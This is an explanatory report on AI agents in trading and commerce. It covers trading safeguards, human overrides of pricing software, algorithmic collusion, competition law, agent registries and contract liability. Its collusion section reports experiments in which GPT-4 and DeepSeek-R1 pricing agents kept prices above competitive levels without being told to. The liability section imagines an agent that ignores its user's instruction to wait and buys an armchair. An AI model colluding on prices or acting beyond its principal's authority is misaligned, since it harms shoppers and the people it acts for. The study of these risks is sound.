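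In the United States, by contrast, the market-wide circuit breaker paused trading on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, and prices never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and other market participants found no significant magnet effect and concluded that the halts had calmed the market, though the exchanges were reviewing a system they run themselves.

The design of the two systems may explain much of this difference. In China only two percentage points separated a short pause from a closed market, so traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. In the United States they had six points and another short pause before they needed to worry about being unable to sell overnight. The E-Mini safeguard probably has an even weaker magnet effect, because it depends on stop orders that other traders can't see.

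Halting some shares and not others also makes it difficult to value exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares. Market makers work out what such a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds.

### AI agents that trade

The existing controls apply however software chooses a trade. The SEC's staff say that Rule 15c3-5 covers all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them, so a broker's limits should reject an AI agent's oversized order like any other. Supervising the agent is harder. Someone watching the fund's algorithm in 2010 could have compared its sales with the 9% rule, but an AI agent may have no fixed rule to check its trades against. A firm bound by RTS 6 must also test a trading algorithm before any substantial update, but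 if an outside supplier updates the agent's underlying model, the firm may not know how much its trading will change.

In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026)). The Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the risks are "likely to increase, potentially rapidly" (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026)). It disagreed with the committee's accusation that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations to see whether AI agents would sell together in a period of stress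 and make a market fall worse.

Limits at individual firms would do little to prevent that kind of herding. Suppose 50 firms' agents each sell $80 million of futures on the same bad news because they run on similar models. Each firm could be well within its limits, yet together they would sell about as much as the fund did in 2010. Only an exchange or a regulator is likely to see the total in time, so price bands and circuit breakers matter more if agents react alike.

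Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the role of humans at a European Central Bank conference in June. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, described AI as "reshaping finance at speed". Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She said more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. The same article cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, though that figure covers far more than trading.

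FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, covers AI agents at brokers more generally. It warns that the agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them and take steps that are hard to trace afterward. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. For high-speed trading, Breeden's remark suggests that firms will have to rely mainly on the restrictions.

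### Would the same controls work for shopping agents?

Preset limits are the easiest control to carry over to agent-to-agent commerce, and AP2 mandates and x402 wallet balances already provide them. An agent with $5 in its x402 wallet can't lose as much as Knight did, but the same kind of fault could still use up the $5 if the agent kept buying a weather forecast it already had. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had come in. A business that runs many agents could do a similar check by comparing each payment with the task that called for it.

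A kill switch is less useful for x402 payments than for exchange orders. Many exchange orders wait before they trade, so a switch can cancel them, but an x402 payment settles as part of the request, so a switch can stop only future purchases. To do that, a company with 10,000 agents would first need to know which wallets they use, much as RTS 6 requires trading firms to know where each order came from.

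Circuit breakers are the hardest to copy. CME could pause the E-Mini because everyone traded the same contract in one place, at a price the exchange could follow second by second. A licence for a particular photograph has no price that can be tracked this way, and x402 sellers run their own servers rather than trading in one place. Each seller could refuse agents' orders for an hour, but separate decisions like these might leave some markets without buyers, as they did in 2010. Circle probably has the closest thing to a common switch, because nearly all x402 payments are in USDC and Circle can pause USDC transfers. A pause would also stop everyone else's USDC payments.

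x402 also has no common way to repair the damage after a fault. On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from their earlier level. If a fault led thousands of agents to overpay through x402, each buyer would have to ask each seller for a refund.

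## What people add when they work beside algorithms

A firm may keep people beside its software to improve results, as well as to limit damage by approving payments and switching off faulty systems. A person may know something the software doesn't, judge an unusual situation better, or get more out of other people because they trust her. Researchers have measured some of these benefits at a stock exchange, among financial analysts and in hotels.

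### The trading floor that closed overnight

In early 2020 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was the only American exchange that still ran a stock-trading floor alongside electronic trading. On 18 March, after several employees tested positive for COVID-19, its owner announced that it would close the floor, and from 23 March all trading was electronic.

In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used the closure of the NYSE floor to measure what the people there had contributed. Comparing the weeks before and after would have mixed the effects of the closure with those of the pandemic, so they used a *difference-in-differences* design. This subtracts the change in a control group of stocks from the change in the affected NYSE stocks over the same period. If pricing errors had risen by 14% in the NYSE stocks and by 10% in the control group (invented figures),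 the closure would account for the extra 4 percentage points.

Without the floor, *spreads* widened. A spread is the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, and anyone who wants to trade immediately pays it. Prices also became less accurate, with pricing errors rising 2 to 6% according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch teaches. An error of 5 cents a share, for example, would grow to between 5.1 and 5.3 cents. That is small for one trade, but it affects every trade in the stock.

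To find out why the floor mattered, Brogaard and colleagues compared two partial reopenings that differed in how the floor operated. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. A second reason, according to Roesch, is that clients can give a broker some latitude. A fund manager might ask her broker to sell by the end of the day but hold back if a large buyer seems to be around. The execution algorithm behind the flash crash had no such latitude.

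The study measures what a market built around people loses when they suddenly leave. A market designed without a floor might not need them. *Vestigial Tails?*, a study of floor brokers, compares the auctions that set closing prices at NYSE and at its electronic rival Nasdaq, and finds that NYSE's work significantly worse. Both exchanges publish a provisional price before the auction. Until 3:55 p.m., NYSE's differed from the final price by more than 1.05%, compared with 0.1% at Nasdaq. NYSE leaves floor brokers' orders out of the provisional figures until 3:55, which probably explains part of the gap. The prices everyone else sees can therefore lack information that helps people on the floor.

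A permanent closure gives a better idea of the long-run loss. *Who Paid the Price when the Livestock Futures Pits Closed?* (2024) follows customers who had used the pits, the rings where traders called out bids for cattle and hog futures. After the pits closed, these customers' electronic orders went through 47 to 119 seconds faster, depending on the animal, but cost roughly 0.5 to 1 basis point more, or $50 to $100 on a $1 million order. The pits had worked best for large orders when many market makers were present.

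NYSE has claimed a larger benefit. In a study published in May 2020, it said floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports that closing the floor had not significantly reduced NYSE's market share. Overall, the evidence suggests that personal dealings add a little value in large or awkward trades, but it doesn't show how much of that value comes from trust and how much from what brokers tell each other.

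### Analysts and difficult companies

Stock analysts depend less on personal dealings in a single trade, so comparing them with software is a better test of judgment. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. It beat most human analysts at predicting stock returns, especially when there was a lot of relevant public information. People did better when a company's value depended on intangible assets, such as patents or brands, or the company was in financial distress.

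They then gave the model the analysts' own forecasts as an additional input. In an earlier version of the results, which the researchers described in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the combined model beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts and did better than the software alone in most years. The combination helped most with extreme errors. According to Maryland Smith (2024), the business school where Cao works, it avoided about 90% of those the analysts made and 40% of those the software made alone.

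These results support the idea that people judge unusual cases well, at least when they have time. An analyst can spend days on a company close to bankruptcy, but staff at trading firms had only minutes during the flash crash.

In the combined model, however, the analysts' forecasts are one input among many, and the model learns how much weight to give them. Nobody overrides the software, so the study doesn't show that a person should make the final decision. A firm that let an analyst replace the model's forecast with her own would get all of her mistakes as well as her knowledge.

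### Hotel managers who leave prices alone

Hotels usually let people make the final decision on prices. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine small hotels, eight of them in resorts, that bought pricing advice from the same company. Its software used bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices to recommend a price for each type of room and arrival date. A manager could accept the recommendation with one click, or open another screen and type in her own price.

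The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once every seven days, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they copied the software's price exactly 84% of the time, or 95% if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. These figures come from cases where the hotel's previous price had matched the recommendation. Across all the data, managers copied the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

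How often managers override the software therefore depends on what counts as an override. HSMAI's *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills* (2025), a set of training slides from a hotel marketing association, says managers override more than 40% of recommendations. Hospitality Net's *The hotel still owns its price. It just stopped setting it* says acceptance is close to universal. Neither explains how it counted. In the nine hotels, managers accepted most recommendations they acted on but let many others expire without a decision.

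When managers typed in their own price, they changed it by about 0.72% on average for every 1% change the software recommended. Garcia and colleagues think the managers were allowing for exaggeration. The software company has a reason to exaggerate, because it benefits when hotels earn more and managers are more likely to act on a large recommended change than on a small one. The researchers estimate from the prices, without having seen the software's code, that it overstated changes by about 20%.

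They also used a model to estimate what would happen if the software set prices alone. In the model, the best price change since the last update is *x* + *y* + *z*. The software has information about *x*. The part *y* reflects what the manager thinks of as soon as she looks at the screen, such as the hotel's chef being on leave, and *z* reflects what she can work out with more time. The loss from a wrong price grows with the square of its distance from the best price, so if nobody ever changes the price, the average loss is proportional to the sum of the variances of *x*, *y* and *z*. If the software sets the price, only the variances of *y* and *z* remain.

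In hotel G, the standard deviations of the three parts were 3.2%, 2.6% and 3.5%. Their squares are about 10, 7 and 12, which add up to 29, so the software would remove roughly 10/29, or about 35%, of the loss. In hotel A, the manager had most of the useful information, and the software would remove only 4% of the loss. The table shows the estimates for three of the hotels, and its middle column counts the manager's time as a cost.

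| Hotel | Loss removed when the manager decides with the software's advice | Loss removed if the software sets prices alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| D | 1.6% | 16.5% |
| G | 1.6% | 35.7% |

In all nine hotels, the manager had more useful information than the software, but the software would have set better prices because the manager rarely used what she knew. About 80% of the gain comes from changing prices more often. In the model, though, hotels do better when the manager decides if she knows enough and can adjust prices easily.

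None of these hotels let the algorithm set prices by itself, so the gains are estimates. They also depend on the assumption that managers leave prices alone because changing them takes effort. If a manager keeps prices steady because her regular guests dislike changes, the estimates are too high. Garcia and colleagues doubt that guests' dislike of changes is the main reason, since managers seem to find it much easier to copy a price than to work one out, and guests can't tell whether a price was copied.

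Some pricing companies offer software that changes prices within a set range and needs the manager's approval for anything outside it. This resembles a spending threshold for a shopping agent. But managers at the nine hotels were most likely to follow the software when it recommended a large change, so their approval might add little.

### Overrides that hurt

Algorithms set most prices at the online fashion retailer Zalando, but staff can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, most of whom worked at Zalando, tested these overrides in two experiments covering more than 700,000 products. In the first, they used forecast profit margins to identify products where staff's prices were likely to do badly, and blocked those overrides. They found that some overrides harmed results and others helped, and that they could predict which. A firm can therefore use software to screen its staff's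 corrections instead of accepting all or none of them.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) analyses a simple override in which a person knows a competitor's price that the software doesn't have. If the competitor charges less than the software's price, the person lowers the price to match. The paper works out when this raises revenue.

An invented example shows why overriding the software helps only under some conditions. Suppose a hotel fills 100 − *p* + 0.5*q* rooms a night, where *p* is its own price and *q* is the price of the hotel next door, both in dollars. The neighbour has usually charged $90, so the software estimates demand as 145 − *p* and charges $72.50. One night the neighbour drops to $60. If the manager matches that price, she fills 70 rooms and takes in $4,200, which is about $31 more than the software's price would have brought in. On another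 night the neighbour drops to $40. Matching now fills 80 rooms and brings in $3,200, which is about $244 less than the software's price would have. The manager was right that the neighbour had cut its price, but she reacted too strongly. The best price would have been $65 on the first night and $60 on the second.

An override can also affect later prices. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary by the consultancy CRA of research by Maxime Cohen and others, points out that managers' changes alter the sales data the software learns from. A manager who often cuts prices unnecessarily may therefore distort the software's future recommendations.

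Matthew Leisten's 2022 working paper *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans* examines how human overrides change competition between firms that use pricing algorithms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a related laboratory experiment in which participants acted as competing firms and set prices over repeated rounds, with help from a self-learning algorithm that tended to keep prices high when it played against itself. Some could hand over all their pricing at the start of each series of rounds, while others received recommendations that they could override. In both groups, prices were lower than when people competed without the algorithm, which may be bad for firms but good for their customers. Participants also relied on the algorithm more when they could override it. The right to override may therefore be useful even to a firm whose managers rarely improve on the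 software, because it makes them more willing to use it.

### What newer models have taken over

Cao and colleagues built their AI analyst before the language models of 2025 and 2026, so the exact size of its lead over human analysts is out of date. Even in their data, the lead shrank over time. Analysts caught up after new kinds of data on the companies became available, provided their employers had also invested in AI. Language models can now read legal notes and transcripts that once needed a person. They have probably reduced analysts' advantage with intangible assets where the facts are written down, but they shouldn't help much with what an analyst learns by visiting a factory.

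People also now add less to routine checking. In Anthropic's test, software caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. They may add less to haggling too, since a stronger model mattered more than instructions in Project Deal.

Knowledge that nobody has recorded has kept its value better. The hotel software already collects competitors' prices, so a manager adds little by watching the hotel next door, but it has no record that the chef is on leave unless someone enters it.

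Language models may make this kind of knowledge easier to use. The hotel managers had to open a separate screen and type in each price, and most of the time they didn't bother. With an AI agent, a manager could write one sentence about the chef's absence and have the agent change the prices for the affected dates. She would no longer set any prices herself, but the hotel would make more use of what she knows. She would still have to notice that the absence matters, and the agent could misjudge how much guests care about dinner.

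## Setting the rules that agents trade under

A hotel manager can improve her prices by telling her AI agent that the chef is away. But she can't easily tell whether her agent and the agent at the hotel next door have both drifted to prices that are too high for guests, and she earns more if they have. Some harms appear only across a whole market, so somebody other than the principals has to look for them and write rules against them.

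### How prices can rise without any communication

Economists say sellers collude when each keeps its price high because it expects rivals to go along with high prices and to punish cuts. Human cartels usually arrange this by talking. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing software could collude without communicating.

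They simulated two sellers of similar products, each run by its own program. In every round, both programs chose a price from the same list of 15, knowing only the prices from the round before. The programs used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table with a score for each price in each situation. Two sellers with 15 possible prices make 225 situations. After each round, a program updates one score:

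new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

The discount factor of 0.95 makes the program take future profit into account. At first it mostly tries prices at random, and over time it more often picks the price with the best score. It starts with no instruction to collude and no information about how shoppers respond to prices. But its table has separate scores for when both sellers charged a high price and when the rival just cut its price, so it can learn to respond differently to each.

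The demand formula from these experiments shows why a price cut might not raise profits. Suppose the granola maker and her rival sell to 1,000 potential shoppers a day, and each bar costs $1 to make.

1. Both charge about $1.78, and each earns $322 a day. Ordinary competition would bring the price down to $1.47 and the profit to $223.
2. One day she cuts her price to $1.60, wins some of the rival's customers and earns $353.
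3. The next day the rival's program drops to $1.47. She does the same, and both earn $223.
4. Over the next few days both programs raise their prices again, until each earns $322.

The price cut gains her $31 once, then costs her $99 the next day and smaller amounts until prices recover. After enough repetitions, a program gives the price cut a low score.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. In the basic set-up, the programs earned about 85% of the extra profit that sellers acting as a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. Groups of three or four sellers colluded less than pairs did, but still substantially.

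### Do the programs really punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found similarly high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then switched off learning and examined what each program would do in every situation.

The response had little to do with punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival still dropped its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. When they matched programs that had trained with different partners, the average price fell 80% of the way back to the competitive level. The one-round cut in the standard test lost money in 92% of pairs, but the researchers calculated that the best strategy for exploiting each program raised profit by 17.5% on average. The programs never found that strategy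 because they had stopped experimenting.

Shoppers pay the same high price whether or not retaliation is what keeps it up, but the difference matters to a regulator, who could force a price cut, look for retaliation, and see it in both cases. Replacing one seller's software might also bring prices down, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs with new partners and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

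### From simulations to petrol stations

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices started to rise much earlier. But random experiments also cost money, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that in many industries the losses during training would bankrupt a firm or get its managers fired.

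A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the training environment to the market. The review also finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Real demand keeps changing, so real programs may have to keep experimenting, as *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) suggests, and this can unsettle high prices.

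The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. But a station might adopt the software because its local market was already changing. To isolate the software's effect, they used adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which should depend much less on local conditions.

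Their 2020 working paper found that the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with a local competitor. In two-station markets, margins didn't change if one station adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had only been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The version published in 2024 found the same pattern, including in three-station markets. Margins rose gradually, over a couple of years according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which is consistent with software that has to learn. But the study infers adoption from prices and doesn't observe how the programs chose prices, and its authors know of no direct evidence that any company behaved anticompetitively.

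Prices can also rise without anything like a cartel. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay model sellers whose software reprices at different speeds. If the granola maker changes her price once a week and her rival's software undercuts her within the hour, a price cut wins her almost no customers. She has little reason to try one, so both can end up charging more without needing to punish each other or learn anything.

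### Language models as sellers

AI agents don't need a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4, a 2023 model, into nearly the same market. Each received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention the competitor's strategy or collusion.

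The prices were above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and they depended on a few words in the agents' instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profit. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level across its 21 runs. Agents with those instructions also wrote more often in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then charged substantially more. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

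These sellers were nearly identical, but real competitors may not be. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced differences between sellers one at a time, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told a "patient" agent to care about long-run profit and a "short-sighted" one to care about immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
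|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data or type of software kept prices lower, but a difference in model size didn't, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. But Fish and colleagues report that high prices survived when their sellers used different kinds of pricing agents, so it is still unclear how much variety is enough to keep prices down. Keppo and colleagues say that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for a useful amount of public data to exist. For now, the laboratory evidence suggests that markets with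 two or three sellers using similar agents deserve the most attention.

### What competition law can reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements. The main American statute bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law bans agreements and "concerted practices". Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and never undercut each other usually break neither law. To stop them, a court would have to order each to ignore the other's prices, which no sensible business could do. Calvano and colleagues point out that software that learns to collude on its own would escape a policy aimed at explicit agreements.

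People still choose the software, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats collusion as a result of the designers' choice of algorithms, which at least gives a court a human decision to examine. But an investigator who read the instructions in Fish and colleagues' experiment would find only an ordinary request to make money. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark warns firms to understand their software, but it doesn't define the offence when nobody agreed to anything.

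Cases are easier when competitors share a supplier. Harrington (2024) explains that outside developers sell pricing software to petrol stations because pricing there is complicated, with several changes a day, and a specialist can often do better than the station's own staff. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the firms that adopt one vendor's software as "spokes" and the vendor as the hub that connects them. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer could profit by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high, a form of "backdoor collusion".

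In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. It alleged that RealPage acted as a hub for competing landlords, who supplied private data about their leases that RealPage used to recommend rents to all of them. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data when its software recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and it must change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

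California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people or firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices, whether or not the data is private. Using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy is illegal, and so is coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible, without ruling out that the sellers acted independently.

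Neither measure covers the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which had no shared supplier or private data and used only each other's past prices. Two shops running the same language model might fall under AB 325's definition, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. Courts haven't yet settled how broadly the definition applies.

Limiting sellers' data can also raise prices. In Australia, the five major petrol retailers used to exchange detailed prices every 15 to 30 minutes through a company called Informed Sources. After a settlement with the competition authority, one of them left the exchange. Prices and profits then rose, though the authority had expected the opposite. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when one seller had less data, so removing data from a market may raise or lower prices.

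Rule-makers have other options, and each has problems:

- A regulator could control the instructions that sellers give their agents. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responds to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But the wording that raised prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment looked harmless, so a list of banned phrases would miss it.
- A regulator could require firms to disclose how their software sets prices. If the disclosure were public, it could help rivals coordinate. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that tells clients not to publish such details because regulators might treat them as a signal to competitors. Confidential reports to the regulator would avoid this, but somebody has to pay for experts to read them.
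- A shopping platform could show sellers more prominently when they cut prices, an approach that Keppo and colleagues trace to Johnson and others. The platform can do this tomorrow without a new law. It may not want to, though, if it earns a percentage of every sale.

### Who may enter

A regulator who suspects that a market's agents all behave alike first has to know whose agents they are and which models they run on. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the identity systems that human trade came to rely on. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames to collect taxes, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could use the courts to enforce a contract. Today American firms must register with a state to sue and be sued there, but AI agents have no comparable system.

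The simplest proposal is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that must answer for it. Hadfield and Koh also consider making the agent itself a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court could seize. Either way, a register would need rules, including how long to keep records of past behaviour. A permanent record deters cheating, but it could also shut out an agent for one accidental breach, or send all the business to a few agents with long histories. Records are also useless if agents can falsify them, and if people could sell an agent's record, a buyer could get a good reputation without earning it.

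For riskier work, Hadfield and Koh suggest licences for agents, much like those for doctors or electricians. An agent that trades in finance might need special training and tests, or might be allowed to use only approved platforms. They leave open whether governments or private organisations should issue the licences.

Private organisations are already deciding some of these questions. Mastercard registers the agents that use its Agent Pay system, and shops decide whether to let agents in. Some platforms rely on user accounts, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person can log in, launch an agent, get banned and open another account. One response is *proof of personhood*, which tries to show that each account belongs to a different human. The World Foundation does this by scanning people's irises. Proof of personhood would stop one person from posing as thousands, but it needs very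 wide adoption to work, and many people may not want their eyes scanned just to shop.

A register would also cost money, which matters for very small payments. A $10 fee would equal the price of 500 two-cent weather forecasts. Large companies could spread the fee over millions of purchases, so a costly register would favour them, and they would probably have the most influence over its rules. Governments may be harder for a single payment firm to control, but they are slow, as the postponed duties in the EU's AI Act show. A voluntary register is quicker to set up, but people running dishonest agents can ignore it unless sellers and payment firms turn away unregistered agents.

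### Open markets and closed platforms

Registered agents could trade on an open web, where anyone's agent could deal with any seller's agent under shared standards, much as any browser can open any website. In a *walled garden*, one company decides which agents may take part. Meta has run something like this since March 2025, when it introduced basic free agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram that only users of its own platforms could reach.

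Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent that a platform lends them for the visit. The granola maker's own agent can carry her preferences from shop to shop and compare prices. The platform's agent is easier to use and has better data about the products, but it may steer her towards what the platform wants to sell. Shahidi and colleagues warn, citing Rothschild and others, that platforms might eventually refuse outside agents altogether. Amazon's block on Meta's Muse is an early example.

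Closed platforms have some advantages. A single owner can remove fraudulent sellers, check quality and compensate users for an agent's mistakes without waiting for an industry committee, while an open system has to build these protections through shared standards. An open system may also come to depend on a few search services that help agents find one another, and these services could charge sellers for a better ranking, as online shops do now.

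Platforms mostly decide for themselves how open to be to outside agents. Standards groups can make it easier to connect, but companies join them voluntarily, and large ones often lead the work, as Mastercard and Visa do at the FIDO Alliance. A government could require large platforms to admit outside agents. The platforms would object that agents can send far more requests than people do, and that someone has to pay for the extra traffic.

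Charging agents for access would address that objection. Shahidi and colleagues describe a Cloudflare service that lets websites charge agents for reading their pages. But the fee affects how many listings agents compare. At one cent a page, checking 500 listings costs $5, which is worthwhile for a washing machine but not for a $6 box of granola bars. A platform with its own agent could also set the fee high enough to keep competing agents out, so a rule requiring open access would probably have to cap the fee too.

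### How far agent markets may reach

Trades between agents can affect people who never chose to use one. Drivers in Germany, for example, paid more for fuel whether or not they knew that software set the price. Tomašev and colleagues want people to limit in advance how such trades can affect outsiders, because agents can make thousands of decisions before anyone reacts. They expect the limits to differ by sector. Regulators might require agents for high-risk work to trade first in a sealed test market, and let low-risk ones skip that step.

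A regulator can use a test market to catch an agent that breaks rules or spends wildly. The regulator is less likely to catch collusion this way, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs behaved very differently with new partners. It would have to test each agent with many others, including those the agent will trade with, and repeat the tests when a developer updates the model.

Limits on money could continue after the test. If agents traded in their own currency, a regulator could cap how much of it each owner may exchange for dollars in a day, say at $1,000. A sudden collapse in the agents' market would then reach bank accounts more slowly, giving staff time to investigate. But a small firm that sold $5,000 of data to agents would need five days to exchange it all, even if it needed the money for wages. People who held the currency would still lose money if its value fell. And if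 staff had to approve every exchange, they would probably start approving requests without checking them carefully, as the testers of Claude Code did.

A payment regulator or central bank could run such a system within one country, but it would have trouble keeping agents in it. Sellers on x402 already accept USDC, which has no daily limit, and they have little reason to switch. But governments could start with the companies that agents can't easily avoid, such as stablecoin issuers and the exchanges that turn digital tokens into bank deposits. Stricter limits there would slow customers who have never used an agent.

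## Who answers for what an agent does

Even with limits on agents, some bad purchases will go through, and somebody will have to pay for them. Suppose the granola maker asks her AI agent to shortlist armchairs and wait for her answer. The agent orders one for $600 instead, and the shop doesn't take returns. The loss could fall on her, the shop, her bank or the company that provides the agent. Contract law determines whether she owes the shop $600, and payment law determines whether her bank has to refund her.

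### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an American model statute from 1999, is now law in nearly every state, though not in New York. Under its section 14, two parties' programs can make a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or read the resulting terms. UETA defines "electronic agent" broadly enough to cover both trading algorithms and AI agents. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, suggests that section 14 could be useful for agents' purchases.

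Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract solely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. That condition matters a great deal for the armchair, because she told the agent to wait.

One of two legal approaches to attribution treats a program as a tool. UETA's drafters took this approach, writing in their official comments that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. On that view, if a buyer's software ignores her instruction to wait, she bears the consequences and the shop can keep its sale.

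The answer is less certain under the law of human agents. An assistant who was told to wait has no actual authority to buy. The shop would have to show *apparent authority*, meaning that something the granola maker did gave the shop good reason to think the assistant could buy for her. A shop account with her card stored in it might be enough. But agency law assumes an agent who can agree to act for someone and owe that person duties, and participants in a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium disagreed about whether it applies to software at all. UETA's drafters wrote that programs might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the statute accordingly.

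UETA also lets a person undo some mistakes. If she types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website and the site gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel, provided she acts promptly. The rule covers an individual's own error in dealing with somebody else's program, so it probably doesn't help when her agent makes the mistake. A site's terms raise a similar problem. The law firm Sheppard Mullin asks in its briefing *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (2026) whether an agent that clicks "I agree" on a site its user has never visited binds her to the terms. The firm advises shops to make sure that a person agrees, or that the user has expressly let the agent agree for her.

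The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which applies only in countries that enact it. Like UETA, it treats a contract as valid even if no person reviewed it, and it attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system unless the parties agreed otherwise. It adds that the other side can't rely on an action the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if that side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. A shop couldn't hold the granola maker to her agent's offer of $60,000 for a $600 armchair. But the shop would have no reason to suspect a problem with an ordinary order at the listed price.

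### Quoine v B2C2

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what one side of a trade "knew" when both sides had traded through programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its own market-making program. B2C2, another market maker on the exchange, used software that traded without human involvement.

In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some passwords, and its program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. With few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's system wrongly treated some customers who had borrowed ether, a digital currency, as having too little collateral. It bought ether on their behalf to repay the loans, at whatever price was on offer. Almost the only offers came from B2C2's program, which offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin,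 for about 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void for *unilateral mistake*. Under that doctrine, a contract fails if one side was wrong about a basic term and the other side knew it. But no person on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

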